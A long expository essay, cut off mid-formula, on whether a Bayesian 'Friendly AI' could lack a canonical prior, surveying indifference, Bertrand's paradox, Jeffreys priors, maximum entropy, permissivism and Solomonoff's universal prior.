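# Whether a Fully Bayesian Friendly AI Could Lack a Universal Way to Set Its Priors

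## The worry and the ideas needed to state it

A Bayesian agent is a reasoner, human or artificial, that holds its beliefs as probabilities and uses a formula called Bayes' rule to revise them when it gets new evidence. Before it sees any evidence, the agent must already have assigned a probability to every hypothesis it can consider. This starting assignment is called its prior, and it has to come from somewhere other than Bayes' rule.

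Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and they argued about it long before anyone tried to build an AI. It became an engineering question in the 2000s, when a group of researchers hoped to build a powerful and reliably benevolent AI on Bayesian foundations. Someone has to choose such an AI's prior, or the process that sets it, before the AI runs. If no choice is the correct one, the AI could follow every rule of its own reasoning and still form false beliefs and act harmfully.

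### What the rule does and what it leaves open

Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease, and we want to know how probable it is that they have it. The two hypotheses are that the patient has the disease and that the patient does not. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. The test comes out positive for 90% of people who have the disease (its hit rate) and for 10% of people who don't (its false alarm rate).

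The probability that someone who tests positive is ill depends on the prior, the probability of illness before the test. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If the prior is 10%, then 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and 90 of them test positive, as do 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of the positive results belong to ill people, so the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 50%. If the prior is 1%, nine of the 10 ill patients test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so the posterior is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

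Bayes' rule is the same calculation in general form. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E given H) is the likelihood, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both the cases where H is true and those where it is false. The separate effects of the prior and the evidence are easier to see in odds. Whatever prior the reasoner starts with, a positive result only multiplies the odds of disease by nine (90% divided by 10%). Odds of 1 to 9 become even odds, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

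Beliefs matter because agents act on them. On the usual Bayesian account, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose treatment is worth 10 points to a patient who is ill and nothing to one who is healthy, and side effects take away 2 points either way. At a posterior of 50%, the expected utility of treating is 5 minus 2, or plus 3, so the agent should treat. At 8%, it is about minus 1.2, so the agent should not. Two agents with the same test result, formula and values can therefore do opposite things without either making a mistake in its reasoning.

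If the test's errors are independent, a second positive result multiplies the odds by nine again. The agent that began at 10% is now at 90%, the one that began at 1% is at 45%, and both will treat. More evidence can therefore make the two agents agree again on what to do, provided it arrives before they have to act. But an agent that began at exactly zero will stay there after any number of positive results, because nine times zero is zero.

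A doctor can base a prior on hospital records of how common the disease is, so the problem rarely troubles anyone in practice. But the records are themselves evidence. To go from "1% of past patients had it" to "this patient has a 1% chance of having it", the doctor has to assume, before looking at the records, that future patients will resemble past ones. If we keep asking what justifies such assumptions, we eventually reach a prior that no records support.

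The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how much the rule leaves open. Most Bayesians accept two core norms. An agent's probabilities must fit together properly (none negative, all summing to one), and when the agent learns something, it must drop the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scale up the rest in proportion. These norms do not settle whether someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, should become more confident that the next one will be black. Some priors that satisfy the norms make that confidence rise, as common sense suggests it should, while others make it stay the same or fall. Even the expectation that the future will be like the past has to come from the prior.

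The standard arguments for being a Bayesian don't help with the choice either. The best known is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its opposite should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost $105 and return exactly $100 either way. The argument rules out probabilities that don't add up, but the probabilities of the doctor at 10% and the doctor at 1% both do. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians think a rational prior must meet further requirements, such as freedom from bias.

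Researchers who study updating in practice face the same problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) measures how well language models revise their beliefs by comparing them with a rational posterior. Such a posterior exists only relative to a prior, so Filbry, Melo and Gal chose a prior themselves and gave it to every agent in the comparison.

### Friendly AI, and why its designers thought like Bayesians

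"Friendly AI" is the older term for what people now more often call aligned AI. In the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used it for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. "Friendly" refers to outward behaviour and does not imply that the machine has anything like human friendliness inside.

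Yudkowsky expected such systems to improve themselves far beyond human ability, perhaps quickly. He therefore ruled out some easy safeguards, those that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would fail in the long run. A Friendly AI had to be safe even when its beliefs about the world were accurate.

A Friendly AI also had to see the world accurately to be friendly at all. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side in fact minimises accidents. The example was meant to show that some disputes which look moral are really factual, but it also bears on priors. A controller with the right goal,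 but a prior that makes it nearly certain of the wrong answer, would act fully in line with its values and still send cars to the more dangerous side for a long time.

The 2001 document already had a section on "Bayesian Reinforcement", but Yudkowsky later wrote that he saw probability theory at the time as one handy tool among many. According to his 2008 essay *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, changed his mind. Jaynes would work the same problem in several ways, show that every legitimate method gave the same result, and trace each rival result to an illegitimate step. Yudkowsky described the result as "Not an answer, but the answer". He had seen other people's plans for safe AI disagree with one another, much as ad hoc statistical methods do, and he decided to hold his own designs to Jaynes's standard by doing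 only what he could see was the one correct way.

The same essay illustrates this attitude with a puzzle. A mathematician with two children remarks that at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are? Many people answer one third, by ruling out two girls and counting the remaining combinations. Yudkowsky answered one half, because a parent of one boy and one girl might just as easily have mentioned the girl. When someone objected that nobody can know how likely such a parent is to mention the boy, Yudkowsky replied that people who answer one third have also assigned that probability, by setting it to 1 without noticing. Any answer depends on an assumption of this kind, and a Bayesian at least makes it explicit.

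Years later, in John Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky was still presenting Bayes's theorem as a law, comparing it to the second law of thermodynamics. He argued that anyone who arrives at well-calibrated beliefs must have combined "sufficiently good priors" with sufficiently strong evidence, whether or not they were consciously handling probabilities. This is a strong claim about the process, but it is rather weak about the starting point because it doesn't define "sufficiently good." A designer who will accept only the one correct method will want to know which prior is correct.

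### The problem on the early research lists

The group knew about this gap. *So You Want to Save the World*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 list of open problems for researchers, includes the question "How can an agent choose an ideal prior?" He included it because a Friendly AI needs as accurate a model of the world as possible to succeed in doing friendly things, once somebody has worked out how to give it friendly goals. He also explained that many people wanted an expected utility maximiser because, without a utility function, an AI's actions are hard to predict, including whether they will be friendly.

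Muehlhauser thought the best available starting point might be Solomonoff induction, a method whose prior favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express. He listed three things still to do:

- An agent only ever collects evidence from places and times where it exists to collect it. This skews what it sees, and if it meets too little evidence to pull it away from its prior, it may draw radically wrong conclusions.
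- The method needed a richer logical language, so that the agent could at least consider worlds with, say, time machines in them, or machines more powerful than any ordinary computer.
- Someone would then have to find a version of the improved method that a real computer could approximate.

The second item is the zero-prior problem from the medical case on a larger scale. A hypothesis that the agent's language cannot express gets a prior of zero, and no evidence will ever raise it.

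Three years later the question was still open and had split into parts. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda, Nate Soares and Fallenstein (2014) began with a seemingly easy procedure, which was to write down some preferences as a utility function and see how much expected utility an agent would get. Calculating expected utility requires a set of possible worlds and a probability distribution over them. Solomonoff had supplied both for a simplified case, in which the agent sits outside the world and observes it through a narrow channel, one bit at a time. A real AI, however, runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to understand. The agenda leaves open which worlds could contain a given agent and what "simple" would mean among them.

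The other part concerns mathematics. If a complicated machine drops a ball into one of two chutes, an agent may know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to work out where the ball will land, because the calculation is too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent with limited computing power therefore needs a prior over unproved logical statements as well as over possible worlds. Soares and Fallenstein reported that no computer could approximate one attractive candidate, and that the other proposals did not seem fully satisfactory. Part of the difficulty, they wrote, was that nobody yet knew which properties such a prior should or could have. They were asking for a satisfactory prior, whereas Muehlhauser had asked for an ideal one.

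They also had doubts about leaving the job to the AI. Given a sound theory of ideal Bayesian inference, people might ask a capable AI to find better and better approximations to it. But asking an AI to find good ways of revising confidence before people understood probability theory would be far harder, because nobody could specify the task exactly.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train them by adjusting the strengths of very many connections using large amounts of data. Nobody writes down an explicit prior for these networks. Trained networks can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this does not mean the training itself is a Bayesian update over the network's connections.

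### Three questions and four positions

Three questions are easy to confuse but can have different answers. The first is whether a canonical prior exists, meaning one that reason alone would single out as correct for any agent. The second is what a Bayesian AI would do if there is none. It would still have some prior, whether from its programmers' judgement, from convention or by accident, and it would reason from that one. The essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* raises the possibility that such an agent could be unable to see that its prior is wrong, even where people can. The third question is whether the AI could act well anyway. The doctor who started at 1% reached the right treatment after a second test, but only because the patient could wait for one.

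People have taken four main positions. Some hold that reason determines the prior, through rules for representing ignorance or through a preference for simplicity. Marcus Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, credits Solomonoff with finding a unique and universal prior based on simplicity. Others hold that no unique prior is needed, because enough shared evidence will bring agents with different reasonable priors to nearly the same beliefs. A third view is that the prior belongs with an agent's values, so an AI should get it from the people it serves. A fourth is that an agent should not rely on a single prior, and should look for actions that work acceptably under many. These positions can overlap. A designer might take the prior from people, expect evidence to correct most of its faults, and still want protection against faults that evidence corrects too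 late.

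## The view that rules for ignorance fix the prior

E. T. Jaynes, the physicist whose textbook changed Yudkowsky's mind about probability, did not think people were free to choose their priors. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) started from the requirement, which he thought indisputable, that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probabilities. If they don't, something other than the information, such as temperament or habit, has influenced at least one of their answers.

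Jaynes thought this mattered because the prior alone can determine what an agent does, as it did for the doctors who started at 10% and 1%. A decision that depends on an arbitrary prior is itself arbitrary.

Jaynes agreed with subjective Bayesians that a probability describes someone's state of knowledge, but he denied that this made it a matter of taste. Yudkowsky took up both ideas in the essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, using the example of a lottery that sells a hundred million tickets. Somebody born with a prior that gives their own ticket a 90% chance of winning could be coherent and would see no reason to change. Yudkowsky still held that the right probability was one in a hundred million. An objective Bayesian can explain the mistake by pointing out that the ticket holder has no information favouring this ticket over the others, but assigns probabilities as if they did.

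A designer who sides with subjective Bayesians such as Leonard Savage could copy the prior from somebody's beliefs. But Lopez-Wild, who is broadly sympathetic to the subjective view, points out in *Testing for Priors* that people often lack beliefs precise enough to copy. Some standard statistical problems need a prior that specifies infinitely many numbers, and statisticians generally pick one that is convenient to compute with and behaves well in the long run. So a good rule for setting priors would be useful even to people who don't think reason requires one.

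### Indifference and the cube factory

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, under which we should give alternatives the same probability if we have no reason to expect one more than another. Each face of an unfamiliar die gets 1/6, and each of a hundred million lottery tickets gets one in a hundred million. The principle has also had scientific successes. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, gave the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who used this kind of reasoning to predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. The prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

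The trouble starts when the alternatives form a continuous range. In an example the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made well known, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and we know nothing else about them. What is the probability that the next cube has sides of at most half a metre?

If we treat all side lengths alike, the answer is 1/2. But we could equally well describe the cubes by the area of a face, which lies between 0 and 1 square metre. A half-metre cube has a face of 1/4 square metre, so if we treat all areas alike, the answer is 1/4. Its volume is 1/8 cubic metre, so treating all volumes alike gives 1/8. We have no more reason to be indifferent about side length than about area or volume, so the principle gives three different probabilities for the same event.

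The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys suggested a partial remedy. For a positive quantity x, he made the prior proportional to 1/x, which gives every doubling the same weight, so squaring or cubing the quantity makes no difference. Suppose the factory makes no cube with a side under a quarter of a metre. Sides now run from 1/4 to 1, areas from 1/16 to 1 and volumes from 1/64 to 1. Counted in doublings, the half-metre cube is halfway along each range, so all three descriptions give a probability of 1/2. The original problem, however, has no smallest cube. There are infinitely many doublings below half a metre and only one above, so the prior puts practically all the probability on tiny cubes. Jaynes also warned that being positive is not enough to justify this prior. It suits a quantity for which a change of scale leaves our knowledge unchanged, and we already know something about scale from the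 factory's one-metre limit.

Indifference can run into difficulty even without a continuous range. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that a finite set of outcomes may not be the right set to be indifferent over. If we divide a ball's possible colors into red and not red, indifference gives red a probability of 1/2, but if we divide them into red, blue and green, it gives red 1/3.

A general-purpose AI would have a further problem because it needs a prior over an infinite list of hypotheses about the world. Shackel notes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that equal probabilities over such a list cannot sum to 1. The total is infinite if each hypothesis gets the same positive probability, and zero if each gets zero. The AI's prior must therefore favour some hypotheses over others, perhaps those with shorter programs, and the principle of indifference does not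 determine which.

### Bertrand's chord and the appeal to symmetry

Jaynes thought that critics had given up on indifference too early, and he tried to show this with the hardest case he could find. In the late 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. A chord is long enough exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. Bertrand found three answers:

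- If the distance from the centre to the midpoint is uniform, the probability is 1/2.
- If we fix one end of the chord and make its direction uniform, 60 of the 180 available degrees give a long chord, so the probability is 1/3.
- If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the inner circle has a quarter of the area.

Jaynes proposed being indifferent between problems instead of between events. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, or which way the observer was facing, so if his question has a definite answer, it cannot depend on them. Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor and asked which distributions of chords would look the same if any of these changed.

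Turning the observer round shows only that direction doesn't matter. Changing the size of the circle rules out the answer of 1/3, because a straw that crosses a small circle also crosses a larger one around it, and the chords must follow the same law on both. This leaves a family of distributions in which the midpoint falls within a fraction x of the radius from the centre with probability x to the power q, for some positive number q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2) to the power q, which is 1/2 if q is 1 and 1/4 if q is 2. Finally, Jaynes moved the circle slightly while leaving the straws where they were. Only q = 1 gives the same law in both places, so the answer is 1/2.

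Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tested the prediction by standing and tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted it very closely. Jaynes explained that any other pattern of lengths would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and that nobody tosses straws with enough skill to produce such a difference.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same symmetries can also produce the other two answers, 1/4 and 1/3. To get 1/4, suppose we throw a dart with a straw attached and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If we then move the circle, the midpoint stays fixed and the chord changes, whereas with Jaynes's straws the line stayed fixed and the midpoint changed. The same demand for invariance now makes q equal to 2, which gives 1/4. Drory got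 1/3 with a spinning needle that first picks a point on the circle and then a direction from that point. In Drory's view, the straw experiment did not confirm a result reached independently by pure thought, because Jaynes had built straw-tossing into the mathematics from the start.

Shackel objects on similar grounds that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. The requirement that a chord in one circle line up with a chord in the circle next to it comes from the straws, not from Bertrand's wording. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) uses a version of indifference that requires only that turning the circle make no difference, and a theorem shows that this allows any answer from 0 to 1.

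We might try to be indifferent about the method as well, by averaging over all the ways of choosing a chord. An average needs weights, and Shackel argues that choosing them brings the paradox back one level up. The best recent reply is *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026). Sassoli de Bianchi divides the range of possible positions into pieces of equal length and requires that shuffling the pieces leave the weights unchanged. He proves that every set of weights meeting this requirement gives the same average, the uniform distribution, so nobody has to choose among them and the regress stops.

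But the proof relies on pieces of equal length, and Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that indifference alone cannot define length. If shuffling equal pieces leaves the probabilities unchanged, the first half of a range must have probability 1/2 and the first quarter 1/4. If squeezing the first half into the first quarter and stretching the second half over the rest also leaves them unchanged, the first quarter must have probability 1/2, so no distribution can meet both conditions. Switching from the side of a cube to the area of its face likewise moves the smaller cubes from the first half of the range into the first quarter.

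Sassoli de Bianchi takes the notion of size from a physical model of the thing thrown. A stick gives 1/2, two pebbles on the rim give 1/3 and one pebble inside the circle gives 1/4. This is reasonable when we know we are throwing sticks. An AI that has to set a prior over every hypothesis at once can't take its notion of size from physics, because it is also uncertain about the laws of physics.

### Jeffreys' rule and the choice of experiment

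In 1946 Jeffreys published a more general rule, which was meant to stop the answer from depending on how we label the possibilities. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how well an experiment can be expected to distinguish one value of an unknown quantity from values close to it. For an unknown quantity θ:

prior(θ) is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) = the expected value of −d²/dθ² log P(data given θ)

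The second derivative measures how sharply the log of the likelihood curves. If it curves sharply, a small change in θ makes the data much less probable, so the data give a precise estimate of θ. For one toss of a coin with probability p of heads, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). This is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Telling a 1% coin from a 2% coin therefore takes far fewer tosses than telling a 50% coin from a 51% coin.

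Jeffreys' rule is attractive because, as *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2025) explains, the prior depends on the probability laws themselves and not on an arbitrary labelling of them. If one person describes the coin by its probability of heads and another by its odds, the rule gives them the same prior in different notation. Indifference fails in the cube factory example because it lacks this property.

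However, the Fisher information depends on the experiment, so the prior does too. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, work through the coin example. If we plan a fixed number of tosses n, the information is n/(p(1 − p)), and the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). If we plan to toss until we have seen r heads, the average number of tosses is r/p. Multiplying this by the information in one toss gives r/(p²(1 − p)). The prior is then proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which gives much more weight to coins that rarely land heads. Its total weight is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution, but updating it on a single head produces one.

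Suppose both experiments end with 8 heads in 20 tosses, as in *Strong Likelihood Principle* (2026). The likelihoods are proportional, so on the usual Bayesian view the two results are equally good evidence about the coin. But the posteriors differ because the experimenters started from different priors. The table shows the chance of heads on the next toss under several priors that people have proposed to describe ignorance about a coin.

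| Prior | Proportional to | After 1 head in 10 tosses | After 8 heads in 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Bayes and Laplace) | a constant | 16.7% | 40.9% |
| Jeffreys, number of tosses fixed | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 13.6% | 40.5% |
| Jeffreys, number of heads fixed | 1/(p√(1 − p)) | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Jaynes, from symmetry | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 10.0% | 40.0% |

The fourth prior comes from Jaynes, who imagined a population so confused by conflicting reports that one more piece of evidence would leave its spread of opinion unchanged. Evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the spread must be flat in the logarithm of the odds. Jaynes defended this prior with the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. If one sample dissolves in water, most people become confident that the rest will too, while the uniform prior gives only a 2/3 probability that the next sample will dissolve. Jaynes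 thought the uniform prior was right for somebody who already knew that both outcomes were possible. If he was right, a designer would still have to decide which kind of ignorance the AI was in.

Most of the differences in the table have shrunk by the 20th toss, so in everyday statistics the choice often matters little. Some statisticians also defend the prior's dependence on the experiment. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships with New* (2013) reports that George Box and George Tiao accepted that the two experiments should lead to different conclusions. In the paper's tests, the stated probabilities matched long-run frequencies much better when each experiment had its own Jeffreys prior. That is an advantage for someone who wants a procedure with a good track record, but it is less helpful if the prior is supposed to describe what an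 agent believes. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) states that statisticians choose Jeffreys' prior for its formal properties, not because it expresses a real belief about the coin.

If a general-purpose AI plans to measure a cube's side with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every length, Jeffreys' rule makes the prior uniform over side length and gives 1/2 again. If it plans to measure the volume in a water tank whose typical error is the same for every volume, the rule makes the prior uniform over volume and gives 1/8. The AI's opinion about the next cube would therefore depend on which instrument it planned to use. An AI that learns from whatever happens to it has no single planned experiment from which to calculate the prior. Jeffreys' rule also has difficulty with many unknowns at once, where Sun and Berger describe it as potentially "seriously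 deficient". The usual replacements, called reference priors, require somebody to group the unknowns and put them in order.

### Maximum entropy and the choice of constraints

Agents usually know something, and Jaynes's best-known rule is for turning partial knowledge into a prior. First we write down what we know as constraints on the probabilities. Then, among all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, we choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

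H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With no constraints, the maximum entropy rule therefore gives the same prior as the principle of indifference.

Jaynes illustrated maximum entropy in lectures at Brandeis in 1962, as *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) recounts. In his example, we learn that a die's average score is 4.5, instead of the 3.5 we would expect from a fair one, and must assign a probability to each face. The maximum-entropy solution makes each face more likely than the face numbered one lower by the same factor, here about 1.45. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) gives the probabilities for faces one to six as 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

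A die that shows only fours and fives could also average 4.5. Jaynes justified choosing the maximum-entropy probabilities instead by counting the orders in which throws can come up. Ten fours and ten fives can come up in 184,756 different orders. Twenty throws with one one, two twos, two threes, three fours, five fives and seven sixes also average 4.5, but they can come up in about 168 billion orders. The frequencies in this second set of throws are close to the maximum-entropy probabilities. As the number of throws grows, nearly all the sequences that average 4.5 have frequencies close to those probabilities.

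A second argument is based on caution, and the philosopher Jon Williamson has made it central to what is probably the fullest modern defence of objective Bayesianism. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. With the maximum-entropy forecast, the expected penalty is about 1.61 for every possible die that averages 4.5. Any other forecast has a higher expected penalty for at least one such die. Williamson says agents should match their beliefs to any frequencies they know and otherwise stay as noncommittal as the evidence allows. This justifies the rule without assuming that ignorance reveals how the die works.

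The second step is therefore fairly well supported, although it depends on the measure of spread. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) gives the formula for an alternative that minimises the sum of the squared probabilities. For an average of 4.5, it gives a six a probability of 0.310 instead of 0.347. For an average of 5, it gives ones and twos a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence could raise. Jaynes doubted that any rival measure could match the counting argument, and this example supports his doubt.

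The first step, setting the expected value at 4.5, is harder to defend. A contributor to the forum discussion *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* asks why an average of past observations should fix the expected value of the next one. If we throw a die once and get a six, the average so far is 6, and entering that as a constraint makes a six certain on every later throw. An ordinary Bayesian with a prior over possible dice would give an average from one throw much less weight than the same average from ten thousand throws, but this requires the prior we were looking for.

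Jaynes acknowledged that his rule works only on what he called testable information, which any proposed distribution clearly either satisfies or violates. The statement "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100" may well be relevant, but Jaynes had no way to turn it into a constraint. Much of what an AI reads is more like that statement than like the average of a die. For continuous quantities, Jaynes also had to add a function describing how densely the possibilities lie. With no other information, the prior equals that function, so for the cube factory we would still have to choose between side, area and volume.

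Leaving out a constraint that matters will produce wrong predictions. Jaynes saw some value in this, because a persistent failure shows that something is missing. Around 1900, physicists kept measuring lower entropy in real systems than classical theory predicted, and they found the missing constraint in the discrete energy levels of quantum theory. But finding it took them about 25 years, and they had to invent new concepts to do it.

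Jaynes conceded that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to determine any prior. His methods need testable information and, for continuous quantities, a problem whose wording suggests the right symmetries. He thought these conditions could be met largely by stating the problem more completely. This is good advice for a statistician working on one problem, but a general-purpose AI would need a complete statement of every problem it might meet, and someone would have to write those statements or build a system that could. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his textbook, Jaynes still called the translation of information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

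### Whether the same evidence permits different conclusions

A correct prior may exist even though nobody has a rule for finding it. The general claim, which philosophers call uniqueness, is that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any question. Permissivists deny this and think that two people with the same evidence can sometimes disagree without either being irrational.

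Roger White argued for uniqueness in 2005 with a thought experiment about pills. Suppose the evidence in a murder trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. The juror could study the evidence, or take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, the juror ends up with a belief that the evidence permits. White thought that permissivists had no good explanation of why the juror should study the evidence instead of taking the pill, and concluded that the evidence does not permit both beliefs.

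Miriam Schoenfield replied for permissivists in 2014 that people weigh evidence by standards they regard as a good guide to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards include the prior. A juror expects to be right more often by following her standards than by choosing a verdict at random with a pill. She has no reason to choose at random just because other people may rationally hold different standards. A weakness of this reply is that the lottery player with the 90% prior could give it too. Moderate permissivists must therefore hold that some coherent standards are irrational, and explain which.

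Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec (2019) argued against the assumption that an arbitrary choice must be unreliable. They imagined a room of ten people who share all their evidence but reason about it in different ways. On every question, nine reach the true answer and one does not, but the person who gets it wrong varies, so each person is right 90% of the time. Someone who picked one of these ways of reasoning at random would still be right 90% of the time. This seems to me a convincing answer to White, but a limited one, because the people in the room have a track record.

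 An AI's first prior has none, because judging a track record already requires a prior.

The blog post *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* (2008) shows how hard it is to say what else could make a prior rational. If we judge a prior by whether it leads to true beliefs, the best one assigns probability 1 to every truth, which confuses being rational with being well informed. We could also require that the prior would have done well had the world turned out differently, but then we have to say which other worlds count and how much. The post uses our own priors to decide this, though its author wishes for something better. It leans towards the view that, within limits, many priors are equally rational.

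For someone building an AI, the two sides differ less than they seem to. If White is right, there is one correct prior, but the argument about the pills doesn't show what it is. If Schoenfield is right, a designer may choose among several reasonable priors but needs some other ground for the choice.

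## The view that simplicity fixes the prior

Simplicity is an obvious ground for choosing between coherent priors. When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, which philosophers call Occam's razor. An AI with an infinite list of hypotheses has to favour some of them anyway. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, expressed this preference for simplicity as a formula. It is now known as the universal prior and is the leading candidate for a canonical prior.

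Solomonoff measured the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the computer programs that produce its predictions. This makes a vague idea measurable, but the result depends on the programming language. Most of the argument over the universal prior is about how much the choice of language matters.

### From programs to probabilities

We write everything an agent observes as one long string of 0s and 1s and assume that some computer program produces the string. Each program is then a hypothesis about the world. To run the programs, we need a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Choosing a universal Turing machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

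Each program then needs a weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, get the weights from the principle of indifference. Suppose the true program is at most 10 bits long, and we treat all 1,024 strings of 10 bits as equally likely. A 3-bit program ignores the remaining 7 bits, so 128 of the 1,024 strings run it and its weight is 1/8. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. In general, a program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of spelling it out by tossing a coin n times, so treating all strings as equally likely favors short programs. These weights don't depend on the 10-bit limit, so we can drop it.

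The probability of some data x is then the total weight of the programs that reproduce them:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program once, without the unused bits at the end. To predict the next bit, the agent compares M for the data followed by a 0 with M for the data followed by a 1. Infinitely many programs fit any data, and M includes them all, but suppose for illustration that the agent has seen 01010101 and only two programs fit. One takes 20 bits and repeats "01" forever. The other takes 30 bits and prints "01" four times, then only 1s. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 0.

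This is ordinary Bayesian updating. A program either reproduces the data or doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0, and learning means eliminating the programs that don't. Hypotheses that give only probabilities, such as "this coin lands heads 60% of the time", can be included too. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that we can give each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and the total is the same up to a constant factor.

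The universal prior handles some cases that the rules for ignorance could not. One is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If we spread our prior evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens, a proportion of exactly 100% has probability zero because it is a single point in a continuous range, so no number of black ravens could confirm it. The universal prior gives more weight to numbers with short descriptions, and 0 and 1 have about the shortest. The hypothesis therefore starts with a probability above zero, and Rathmanner and Hutter show that the agent's confidence in it approaches certainty as it observes more black ravens.

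One odd consequence of the simplicity prior is that an agent assigns a higher probability to seeing a non-black raven after 1,000,000 black ones than after 982,093. After n black ravens, the probability that the next one is some other colour is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n, and 1,000,000 has a shorter program than 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that both probabilities are tiny, and that people seldom know exactly how many ravens they have seen.

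Relabelling also causes less trouble here than in the cube factory. A program can turn a hypothesis about the sides of cubes into one about their volumes with a short routine for cubing numbers. The routine adds a few bits and changes the hypothesis's weight by a fixed factor.

No computer can calculate M exactly. If we run more programs for longer and add the weight of each one that reproduces the data, the total rises towards M. But some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general method can identify them all, so we never know how far the total still has to rise. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the universal prior to perfect chess, which programmers can't achieve but can try to approximate. The comparison is slightly too favourable, because computable substitutes built on different machines need not converge on the same predictions.

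### What the universal prior guarantees

The case for the universal prior rests mainly on a property called dominance. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, state it with an explicit constant. Let U be a universal machine and T any other machine, and let q be the code that makes U imitate T. Then, for all data x,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−length of q) × M_T(x)

This is because every program for T also runs on U once we put q in front of it. The machines T cover every prior that a computer could calculate. Suppose a statistician writes a prior as a 500-bit program. The universal prior will give any data at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that the statistician's prior gives them. That fraction is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as more data comes in.

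The same trick of putting an interpreter in front of a program gives the invariance theorem. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on machine U, and K_V(x) is the length on machine V, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

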